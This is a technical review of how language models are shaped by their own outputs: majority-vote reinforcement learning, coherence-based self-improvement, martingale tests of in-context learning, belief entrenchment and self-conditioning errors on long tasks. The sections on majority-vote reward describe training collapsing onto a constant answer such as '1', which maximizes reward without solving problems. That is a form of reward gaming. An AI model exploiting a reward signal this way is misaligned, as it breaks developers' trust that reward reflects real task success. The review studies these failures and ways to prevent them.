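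The number of errors can still matter. Rahman and colleagues replaced the true answers to some training questions with the model's own most common wrong answer, so the errors resembled wrong votes more closely than random flips do. Most models did nearly as well with up to 30 per cent of the answers wrong. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when 70 per cent were wrong, but Llama models got worse results once half were wrong, as did Qwen on puzzles about graphs. The theory allows for such differences, since both shrinkage and the alignment of errors can vary between models, but nobody has measured which was responsible.

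### Why the two kinds of training still diverge

Training with votes can produce different results from training with true answers, even when the two match closely at each step. Wilson and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with votes and another with true answers, on the same questions in the same order. After 20 steps, they tested both on 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 24 percentage points with votes and 26 with true answers. But the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts rose only from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with votes, compared with 84.5 per cent with true answers. Training with votes had mostly taught the model to give, in a single attempt, answers that it could already find by voting.

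Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not clearly close the gap, perhaps partly because the errors in different steps are slightly related. The voting errors had an average cosine of 0.03 between steps, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for true answers. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues measured, the errors added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

This suggests an explanation for the later collapse. If the answer 1 wins the vote on several questions, each of those votes pushes the model towards writing 1. That makes 1 more likely to win on other questions, which strengthens the push. This error has the same direction on every question, so it does not cancel out. Shafayat and colleagues also used batches of only 16 questions, while in the models Wilson and colleagues measured, the shared direction of the true gradients began to dominate at about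 40 to 70 questions.

Wilson and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their training lasted only 26 steps, and they studied it in detail only up to step 20. They do report that the vote-trained model's outputs became much more random after step 15. This could be an early sign of the same problem, since the collapsed model in the DAPO experiment also wrote nearly random text. They expect true answers to have the greatest advantage where mistakes recur across many questions, as with widespread misconceptions, or where training repeatedly returns to the same questions.

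### Self-improvement as a search for coherence

Because errors cancel, a useful signal can survive bad votes, but this doesn't explain where the signal comes from. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that in several related methods it comes from what the model learned in pre-training. They define the *coherence* of a complete set of answers, one for each question, as the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to all the answers together. This probability is the probability of the first answer, multiplied by that of the second given the first, and so on.

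They illustrate this with a person's choice of sauces. There is a 30 per cent chance that the person has mayonnaise with both burgers and fries. Otherwise, the person has either mustard or another sauce with burgers, and either ketchup or another sauce with fries, and each of the four combinations has a 17.5 per cent chance. Considered separately, mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a 35 per cent chance, so each is a better guess than mayonnaise. But the chance of both together is only 17.5 per cent, so the most coherent answer is mayonnaise with both.

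A program can search for coherent answers to a set of questions by repeatedly choosing one question and drawing a new answer to it, given the current answers to the others. Qiu and colleagues prove that debate between two copies of a model is a version of this search with two questions, and that some other forms of self-training are close to it. Majority-vote reward differs because it compares several answers to the same question, and answers to different questions affect one another only through the model's shared weights.

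Qiu and colleagues tried the search on sets of 100 school mathematics questions, using a Llama model with 1 billion weights that read its own answers as examples. Its accuracy rose from 25 to 36 per cent after 40 rounds, although it usually peaked about halfway through. On new questions, accuracy rose from roughly 30 per cent to 40 per cent.

The theory makes two main assumptions. One is that the order of the answers does not affect their joint probability, which is only approximately true of language models. The other is that the pretrained model's probabilities are close to those of the process that produces the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that the closer these probabilities are, the higher the worst-case accuracy the method can guarantee. They note that a method with the best guarantee can still do worse than others in practice, and they have not compared this method with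 the alternatives.

They predict that accuracy can fall by an arbitrarily large amount if the search covers too many questions in an area where the model has seen few correct answers. This could happen, for example, if every question gets the same answer. Suppose a model gives each correct answer a probability of one half, and at first gives the answer 1 a probability of one in a thousand. After it reads 20 answers of 1, the pattern leads it to give another 1 a probability of 99 per cent.

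You can measure coherence in bits. An answer with a probability of one half adds one bit, and a lower total means higher coherence. For 100 questions, the correct answers total 100 bits and the constant answer totals about 201, so the correct answers are more coherent. For 1,000 questions, the constant answer is more coherent, because it totals only about 214 bits while the correct answers total 1,000.

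Qiu and colleagues respond to a similar objection by saying that pre-training makes most coherent but false sets of answers improbable. In this example, that protection lasts only while the number of questions is small. In their early experiments, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow range. They reduced this problem by drawing about half of the new answers from the model as it was before it had read the later ones. They also predict that the search can produce text that is predictable to the model but hard for people to read, and they saw some signs of this after many rounds.

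Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, call a model coherent if it gives the same answer probabilities for equivalent questions, such as two wordings of one problem. They make a model coherent by changing it as little as possible. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 with one wording and 0.5 with the other. If the size of the change is measured by squared differences, the closest coherent model gives 0.7 for both.

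If an ideal model would give 0.8 to both wordings, the total squared error falls from 0.10 to 0.02. If it would give 0.95, the error falls from 0.205 to 0.125. The improvement is 0.08 for any ideal model that treats the two wordings alike. One of the answers can still get worse, as the first does when the ideal is 0.95. Mohri and colleagues prove this kind of improvement for a broad class of distance measures. A model that always answers 1 is also coherent in their sense, but it is usually far from the original model, so their method would not choose it. Majority-vote reward doesn't require the model to stay close to the original unless the developer adds that requirement.

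### Ways to prevent the collapse

The simplest safeguard is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 per cent of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and found that accuracy on these peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other tests. This works well when a few true answers are available. Without them, a developer could watch for a sudden rise in agreement or divergence, but in this experiment both rose at about the same time as accuracy fell, so they would give little warning. Stopping early also gives up any improvement that longer training on true answers would bring.

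Shafayat and colleagues also had the original model vote once on every question, then used the stored majority answers throughout training. A model that answers 1 to everything is then rewarded only on questions whose stored answer is 1, so this strategy no longer maximizes reward. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to training with fresh votes. But a model now earns the highest reward by reproducing all the original model's majority answers, including the wrong ones.

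Wilson and colleagues found another drawback to using stored answers from the original model. At step 20, the original model's votes were right on 33 per cent of questions and the current model's on 35 per cent, but the original model's votes delivered only 63 per cent of the true update, compared with 98 per cent for the current model's. Using stored answers therefore seems to make learning more stable but somewhat slower.

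A compromise is to take the votes from a separate teacher model that slowly follows the one in training. Suppose the teacher's weights move 1 per cent of the way towards the student's at each step. If the student suddenly changed and then stayed the same, the teacher would cover 63 per cent of the distance in 100 steps and 99 per cent in about 460. Answering 1 to everything would earn the student little reward at first, because the teacher's votes would still go to other answers. But if the student drifted that way for long enough, the teacher would follow, and the constant answer would again earn the full reward. A slow teacher should therefore delay a collapse, giving the developer more time to notice it, but might not prevent it.

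Training on easier questions can also help. When Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy did not collapse during three passes over the data, and it reached about the same level as when they trained on the whole set with true answers. They could select the easy questions without an answer key by choosing those on which the original model's samples agreed most. Agreement soon reached about 90 per cent, which left little reward to gain by changing the answers. They think accuracy could still collapse with longer training.

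Training on very small sets of problems may be stable for a similar reason. When the model trained on the 30 problems of a single competition, it soon settled on one answer to nearly every problem, but its accuracy remained high. However, the trained model was only slightly more accurate than a majority vote among the original model's answers.

The model's earlier training also matters. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only models specialised in mathematics improved reliably with majority-vote reward. A Llama model with 3 billion weights did not, but it improved substantially with this reward after they trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. The same preparation did not help when the problems came with final solutions but no reasoning. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the worked examples taught the model to reach its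 answers through reasoning that supports them, and that reinforcement learning could then strengthen this habit.

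## A fixed model given samples of its own predictions as data

Retraining and reinforcement learning change a model's weights, but a model's outputs can also affect its later predictions just by being in its context. If a language model reads ten coin tosses and then writes an eleventh, it may treat the invented toss as real when it predicts the twelfth.

The martingale property requires that such invented tosses leave the model's predictions unchanged on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, define it as follows. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be the observations so far. For every n and k, and every possible value z,

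P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ).

The left side is the model's prediction for the next observation. The right side is its prediction for an observation k steps ahead, averaged over everything it might generate in between.

Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. The company asks a language model to generate the other 50 results one at a time, adding each to the context. These invented patients provide no information about the drug, so on average they should not change the model's prediction for the next real patient.

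### Why a Bayesian learner has this property

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability and updates these probabilities with Bayes's theorem as data arrive. It has the martingale property if it treats the data as *exchangeable*, which means their order carries no information. Tosses of a single coin are exchangeable, since two heads followed by a tail are as likely as a tail followed by two heads.

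The next toss and the one after it are therefore interchangeable, and the learner must give both the same probability of heads. Its probability for the later toss is also the average of what it would predict after a head and what it would predict after a tail, weighted by the probability it gives each outcome. So its current prediction equals the weighted average of its updated predictions.

Suppose the learner starts with a uniform prior, meaning that it considers every possible chance of heads equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). With 7 heads and 3 tails, that is 8/12. If it now samples a toss from its own prediction and adds it to the data, a head raises the probability to 9/13 and a tail lowers it to 8/13. The average is

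8/12 × 9/13 + 4/12 × 8/13 = 104/156 = 8/12.

Conversely, a theorem by Bruno de Finetti implies that, under mild conditions, any model whose predictions are exchangeable acts like a Bayesian learner with some prior. So a model that fails the martingale property on coin tosses cannot be a Bayesian learner that treats the tosses as exchangeable, whatever its prior.

### A single run settles at a random value

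If the learner keeps adding its own samples, each new simulated toss moves its prediction less than the one before. After 1,000 tosses, one more moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Each run therefore settles at a value, which varies from run to run. Starting from 7 heads and 3 tails, the final values average 8/12, and 95 per cent of them lie between 0.39 and 0.89. In 11 per cent of runs the value is below one half, so the learner ends up expecting more tails than heads without any new tosses of the real coin.

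The spread of final values matches the learner's original uncertainty about the coin. Each run in effect picks one coin that is compatible with the ten real tosses, then generates tosses from it. Statisticians use this to measure uncertainty, and they call the distribution of final values a *martingale posterior*. *TabMGP* (2025) describes a version for TabPFN, a network that reads a table of data in its context and predicts missing labels:

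1. Start with the real table and copy the inputs of a randomly chosen row.
2. Sample a label for these inputs from TabPFN's prediction, and add the new row to the table.
3. Repeat until the table is long enough, then calculate the quantity of interest from it.
4. Return to the real table and start again. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the quantity is.

The same samples mislead if someone keeps a single run and treats it as data. After 10 real tosses, the learner's belief about the probability of heads has a standard deviation of 0.13. After another 990 tosses sampled from its own predictions, the standard deviation is about 0.015, so the learner is nearly certain of a value it reached mostly by chance.

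The martingale property is the most we can expect from a learner that mistakes its own samples for observations. If the learner could recognise its samples, it could ignore them and so meet the stricter standard of cumulativity.

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) also use the word "martingale" in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*, but for a much weaker property. They compare each token that a model samples with the probabilities from which it was drawn, add up the differences, and prove that the running total is a martingale. When a model gives heads a probability of 2/3, for example, the difference is 1/3 for a head and −2/3 for a tail, which averages to zero. This holds for any model that samples from its own predictions, even one that makes heads a little more likely at every step until it writes nothing else, so the result does not show that the predictions are stable.

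### What tests of language models found

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, for some tasks, GPT-4. The prompt listed 20 to 100 observations and stated that they were independent draws from the same source. The model then continued the list, usually 200 times for each setting. The researchers calculated three statistics:

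- The first is the average of the first half of the generated values minus the average of the second half. It should be close to zero, because predictions should not drift as the list grows.
- The second multiplies each generated value by the one after it and by one further along, and compares the averages of the two products. It detects a model that copies or avoids its most recent value.
- The third measures how much the runs differ from one another. This spread should shrink at a known rate as the model reads more real data.

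They ran a Bayesian learner through the same procedure and counted a violation when the first or second statistic fell outside the learner's 95 per cent range.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Coin with a 30, 50 or 70 per cent chance of heads | Most models stayed within the range when they generated half as many tosses as they had read, but violations were more frequent at twice as many |
| Numbers from a bell curve with mean −1 and variance 1 | Clear violations in every model except GPT-3.5 |
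| Patients with or without fever, diagnosed with a disease or not | Violations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models reported |

GPT-3.5 did not behave like a Bayesian learner on the bell curve either. The numbers it generated had a variance of 0.71, while a Bayesian learner's would have a variance above 1, because the learner's uncertainty about the mean adds to the variance of the source.

With coin tosses, the violations grew as runs got longer. When Llama-2 and Mistral generated ten times as many tosses as they had read, their outputs kept drifting towards heads. Falck and colleagues suggest that a model may have a small chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each step. If that chance were 1 per cent, 63 per cent of runs would include a departure within 100 steps. They removed runs with unusual averages before calculating the statistics, so their figures probably understate the worst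 violations.

On the third statistic, the spread for Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than it should as they were given more real tosses, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when given only a few. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 were closer to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models trained to follow instructions, did worst overall. That training may have caused the difference, but the models differed in other ways too. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of tosses brought it closer to satisfying the martingale property, though it still failed some checks.

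The test requires that the model cannot distinguish its own samples from the observations. GPT-4's chat interface labels who wrote each passage, so the researchers requested one toss at a time and moved each answer into the user's part of the prompt. The results therefore do not show whether a model would discount tosses it could identify as its own.

### Whether the violations matter

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian. A Bayesian learner ignores the order of the tosses, while a language model often changes its prediction when someone shuffles them. But the researchers argue that the useful question is how much accuracy the model loses as a result. They measure this loss in bits, as the model's extra surprise at each new observation compared with an ideal Bayesian learner's.

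The average loss from using one arbitrary order of the observations provably has two parts, the loss that remains after averaging the model's predictions over many orders and the loss that this averaging removes. For Qwen2.5 models that had read 256 coin tosses, the total loss was only 0.020 bits per toss with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits with 14 billion, after a 1 per cent share of uniform guessing was mixed in. With few observations, the models' predictions were also much closer to a Bayesian learner's than to the raw share of heads.

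Chlon and colleagues traced the effect of order to positional encodings, the signals that mark each token's place in the sequence. They trained small networks on coin tosses and found that shuffling the tosses slightly changed the predictions of networks with any of four common kinds of encoding, but not those of networks without one.

This is a good defence of in-context learning from real data, but Chlon and colleagues did not feed the models their own samples, which can make a small error build up. For example, a model might always give heads a probability 6 percentage points above the share of heads it has read. With real tosses of a fair coin, it would predict heads at about 56 per cent every time, an excess loss of about 0.01 bits per toss. If the share is 50 per cent after 256 tosses and the model then adds its own samples instead, the share reaches 60 per cent on average by about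 1,360 tosses and keeps rising until almost every new toss is a head. Chlon and colleagues measured a similar excess loss in Qwen2.5, but that doesn't show whether real errors lean consistently in one direction. The drift in Llama-2 and Mistral suggests that they sometimes do.

Training a network specifically for Bayesian prediction has not removed the problem. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) tests networks like TabPFN, whose training on simulated datasets should make them approximate a Bayesian learner. Every model tested violated both of the paper's consistency conditions. One condition, marginalization, requires a prediction to equal the average of the predictions the model would make after filling in another unknown value. *TabMGP* still describes TabPFN as better suited to generating its own data than a general language model, because TabPFN ignores the order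 of its examples and its training aims at calibrated probabilities.

### Collapse inside the context

Ott connects these loops with model collapse in training and proposes the term *context collapse* for text that degrades as a model keeps generating. The evidence is a single example, in which a small DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion weights had to calculate the profit on a house that someone bought for $80,000 and repaired for $50,000. The model began by working through the costs sensibly but ended in broken phrases and invented words. Its weights had not changed, so Ott attributes the decline to poor text building up in the context. Ott does not report how often this happens.

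Ott proves no theorem about context collapse itself, but one of the theorems about refitting a bell curve describes a similar loop, in which M new numbers accumulate with the earlier ones in each round. Ott proves that the mean and variance both settle in practically every run. The mean is a martingale with a random final value, like the coin learner's prediction. The variance shrinks on average, but only to

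sin(π/√M) / (π/√M)

of its original value. With ten numbers per round, that is 84 per cent.

The theorem assumes that the numbers come from the fitted curve, that each round adds the same amount of data and that nothing is discarded. It applies whether the fitting happens in a model's weights or in its context, so a fixed model that predicted each new batch by fitting a bell curve to every number in its context would not collapse. The theorem therefore cannot explain the failure in the DeepSeek example, which must have another cause, such as a systematic error in the predictions or a loss of relevant information among thousands of tokens.

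A loop that discards its earlier context is closer to replacement. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) gave four models the opening sentences of books, film scripts and news articles. A model rephrased a sentence 50 times, each time seeing only the previous version. When it always chose the most likely token, it soon repeated itself. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Random sampling produced many more distinct sentences, and longer originals usually did too.

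Geng and colleagues also prove that when the same model, with the same prompt and settings, repeatedly rephrases two different collections of sentences, the KL divergence between the two sets of results never grows from one step to the next. Rephrasing can therefore blur the differences between the originals, but it cannot restore a difference it has erased. This holds even if the sentences become more varied, because the added variety comes from the sampling, not from the originals.

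### Predicting a change of belief from the starting belief

Coin tosses make the theory easy to check, but models more often take their own arguments as input. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of the same principle to reasoning. If you could predict that thinking about a question would make you more confident, you should already be more confident. So across many questions, a reasoner's starting belief should not predict which way that belief will move.

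He and colleagues express each belief b as a probability between 0 and 1 and fit the line

b_after − b_before = β₀ + β₁ × b_before + error.

The Martingale Score is the slope β₁. With a score of 0.1 and no overall shift, a belief of 0.8 would on average rise to 0.83 and a belief of 0.2 would fall to 0.17. A positive score means reasoning tends to push beliefs further in the direction they already lean, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*.

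The study tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4. The models reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of themselves, with three system prompts. The questions came from forecasting sites, from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and from decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper.

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the Reddit questions. These figures are per reasoning step, so the effect over a whole answer may be larger. DeepSeek R1 scored significantly lower than the other models. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking made little difference overall.

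All three negative scores came from paper decisions where the model was prompted to defend its existing belief, which is odd because this prompt should have produced the strongest entrenchment. With debate, no forecast score was significant, and He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall. But for paper decisions, 13 of the 18 scores were higher with debate than with step-by-step reasoning.

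To relate the Martingale Score to accuracy, He and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. Among the forecasting setups with step-by-step reasoning, those with a Martingale Score near zero had Brier scores slightly below 0.25, while those with a Martingale Score of about 0.04 had Brier scores above it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not establish this relationship for paper acceptance decisions, perhaps because acceptance is a noisy measure of quality.

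The researchers compared setups, each a combination of model, prompt and method. Something else about a setup could therefore cause both the entrenchment and the errors, although the researchers controlled for several such factors. Reasoning also moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, so it may not have made the entrenched setups worse, even though they were less accurate than others.

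A score of zero would not prove that a reasoner has the martingale property. A model that raised every belief by 0.1 would have a slope of zero, but all its changes would still be predictable. A positive score also doesn't always indicate faulty reasoning, because if a model's first answer is too cautious, moving further in the same direction corrects the mistake.

Measuring the model's beliefs is also difficult. He et al. had GPT-4o assign a probability before reading any of the reasoning and again after each step. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two people who rated about 20 problems each. But the instructions asked GPT-4o for its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score may be a better measure of how the reasoning would change a reader's mind than of how the model changed its own.

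The experiment also does not isolate the effect of a model reading its own text. A model might write one-sided arguments because its opening opinion is in its context, or because the weights that produced that opinion also make arguments for it more likely. One could test this by replacing the opinion with its opposite and seeing whether the later arguments support the replacement or the model's original view.

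## A model carrying out a long task with its earlier answers in view

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a long arithmetic task to test how a model's own earlier answers affect its later ones.

The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the totals after those two words are 88 and 57. The dictionary stays in the context and the user supplies the words in order, so the model needs no outside knowledge or planning.

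In the main experiments, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the total changed by the right amount, so a model that reported 60 instead of 57, then correctly added 10 to get 70, made only one mistake.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models compared, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them, but they made mistakes when they had to do both while keeping a running total.

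### How errors compound

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing t steps without a mistake is pᵗ. This chance falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps for a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right and 693 for one that gets 99.9 per cent right. Small improvements in accuracy per step can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

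*Self-conditioning* is a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. For example, suppose a model's error rate starts at 1 per cent and rises by one percentage point for every mistake already in the context. Over 200 steps, it makes 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 2 for a model whose error rate stays at 1 per cent. By the last step, its average error rate is about 7 per cent.

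Both models have the same 13 per cent chance of a perfect run, because the error rate doesn't rise until after the first mistake. So self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B makes its first mistake so early. Self-conditioning matters more when a task can still succeed after a few mistakes, or when someone might correct them later.

### Writing the model's history for it

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. This could happen because the context gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes, and in an ordinary run both happen together. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely, but several difficult steps in a row could produce the same pattern.

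Sinha and colleagues therefore replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They varied the share of wrong answers from none to all and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower than on the first turn even when the history is entirely correct, the drop is due to the longer context, and any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises is due to the errors, because the number of turns is the same.

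Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even after a correct history, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models lost less accuracy from length alone. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which have between 235 billion and about a trillion weights, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy still fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose.

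Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning has the same origin as in-context learning. The model continues the pattern in its context in both cases, and that pattern can be a list of wrong totals. Larger models are better at finding likely continuations, which may be why size did not help. In the Bayesian tests with coin tosses, a model was supposed to learn from the values in its context, but an old total contains no information about how to add.

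Zhang, Press and colleagues had found a related effect earlier, in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working through several steps, such as whether a number is prime. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then explained. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime, then explained that 9,677 equals 13 × 745, though that product is 9,685. When asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

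Across three sets of 500 questions, ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its false explanations as false when shown them separately, and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call these errors snowballed hallucinations because they seem to result from the models staying consistent with a wrong first word. The researchers did not replace that word to see whether the explanation changed, so their evidence for the cause is weaker than the evidence from the artificial histories.

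### What removed the effect and what did not

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, a mode that Qwen's developers trained with reinforcement learning. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations:

- Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, so it may weaken the habit of continuing whatever pattern is in the context.
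- The software deletes the model's reasoning after each turn and keeps only the answer, so the model may approach each turn afresh.

In the inspected reasoning, the models did not refer back to their earlier totals, which fits the second explanation. Presumably they added up all the numbers again. If so, they avoided the wrong totals by not using them, rather than by reading them and correcting for them.

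Sinha and colleagues also kept only the most recent turns in Gemma3-12B's context, and the fewer they kept, the longer the model stayed accurate. This works because each new total depends only on the last one. It would fail on a task where turn 100 requires a fact from turn 3.

Other remedies helped little. Asking Gemma3 models to write out their reasoning step by step did not remove self-conditioning, although the test was imperfect because the researchers had to invent the reasoning in the artificial history. Asking models to check their previous total before continuing helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks used up the context sooner, and accuracy then fell sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited from checking and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

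Later experiments bear on both explanations. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) trained three small models by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, then tested them on social reasoning with three wrong answers to the same question already in the context. This training raised average accuracy by only 2 to 9 percentage points, compared with 19 to 47 points when the training contexts also included wrong answers. Rewarding correct answers may therefore not be enough to overcome wrong answers in the context unless the model also sees such contexts in training. But these models had at most 4 billion weights, so larger models trained for longer to reason could respond differently.

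Even if the second explanation is right, deleting old reasoning can hurt performance. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a fixed-length code. This takes 196 calls to software tools, and the model must carry four large numbers from one call to the next. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code got it right, but another 71 runs never produced one. When Pai and Xian removed the earlier reasoning from the context, the success rate fell sharply. Putting the same words back as ordinary messages didn't help, and the model usually failed within 24 steps.

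That last result suggests that a model treats text differently depending on where it appears. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment that moved wrong claims, word for word, from a model's own reasoning to a message from the user, a tool or a memory. The model then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

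### Reasoning models that read wrong drafts

Reasoning gives less protection when the model has to read the earlier attempt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem together with a wrong solution, usually from another model, and told them to verify that solution before writing their own. The table shows average accuracy on the harder problems from four mathematics competitions.

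| Model | No draft (%) | One wrong draft (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52 | 36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51 | 18 |

Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning removed the effect in the model family that includes Qwen3-32B. The most likely reason for the difference is that a model keeping a running total could ignore its earlier answers, while these instructions made it study the draft.

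Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. On a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, solutions written after seeing a wrong draft were closer to it in structure than solutions written without one, so the draft influenced more than the final answer. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answer, its accuracy gradually fell, whereas taking a majority vote among separate attempts improved it.

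Nam and colleagues found larger losses of accuracy in commercial models. They put five wrong answers into the context as the model's own earlier replies, then asked the same question again. Averaged over GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy dropped by 36 per cent in programming and 37 per cent in spatial reasoning. A wrong answer from the user lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the drop was not simply due to the answers being presented as the model's own.

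Unlike the running total, this test repeats the same question, so the model can fail by copying the old answer. When small open models chose wrongly on a science test after five wrong replies, between 65 and 94 per cent of their wrong choices repeated the planted answer. Copying cannot explain the errors in the running total, because each turn has a different answer.

Wrong text in the context therefore still worsened the performance of models released in 2025 and early 2026, but only slightly for the strongest reasoning models that Cheng and colleagues tested. Neither study covers GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so neither shows whether the newest models still have the problem.

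### Which part of a long task fails

A single score for each turn hides differences between the subtasks in that turn. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, run without reasoning, a ledger of 400 records. For each record the model had to increase a counter by one, copy a code, add two numbers and report whether the code had appeared before.

The counter never failed in 8,000 steps. Errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.2 per cent of steps in the first half to 1.1 per cent in the second, mainly because the later steps included repeats from much further back and the model began to report new codes as old. The rise remained when Serval counted only steps before the model's first mistake of any kind, although this left just five late errors on each of two computers. So at least part of the rise probably does not come from self-conditioning.

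Serval then raised the counter in one of the model's earlier answers by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value and never returned to the right one. It still added one each time, so every later step would be correct under Sinha and colleagues' scoring. An old error can therefore persist without causing new ones, and checking only the final answer doesn't show which kind of error made it wrong.

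A reminder of the correct count before every message repaired the counter within two steps in every run. In a harder test, where irrelevant text before each message kept disrupting the counter, a single reminder repaired it for at least five steps in only 8 of 15 runs, and the counter later failed again in 4 of those 8.

Other studies separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) reports that, among first errors in arithmetic procedures, the share caused by losing track, such as using the wrong number or skipping a step, rose from 22.5 to 36.3 per cent as the procedures got longer. Because these were first errors, no earlier mistake could have caused them. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that, in controlled edits to long answers, the correctness and length of the earlier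 part each affected what followed.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) looked at tasks of different lengths and suggested that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a person would need. Ord later concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, which seems to contradict self-conditioning.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that these success rates cannot settle the question. Suppose an agent fails at 10 per cent of steps in half of its tasks and at 1 per cent in the other half. The failure rate within each task stays constant, but the overall rate falls from 5.5 per cent on the first step to 2.2 per cent on the twenty-first, because most of the runs still going by then are on the easier tasks. The same success curve could even come from tasks in which the failure rate rises as the task goes on.

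Zhao also ran the same task at two lengths and compared accuracy on the early steps that both versions shared. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, doubling the length lowered accuracy on those steps. The longer lists in the prompt seem to have caused the largest part of the drop. An agent can therefore do worse on a long task from the beginning, before it has any errors of its own to read.

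### Agents that act in an environment

Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed agent runs and looked for cases where the agent kept repeating or building on its mistakes. They estimate that about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resemble self-conditioning. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue, someone reading a finished run cannot tell whether an earlier error caused a later one or whether the task was simply hard.

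In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested the cause directly in ALFWorld. In ordinary runs, Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.1 per cent of the time when it had made no invalid actions, and 6.7 per cent of the time when failed actions and their error messages filled at least 40 per cent of the history. They then stopped runs partway, inserted up to three failed actions that had changed nothing in the simulated house, and let the agent continue with as many actions left as before. For comparison, they inserted neutral turns of the same length.

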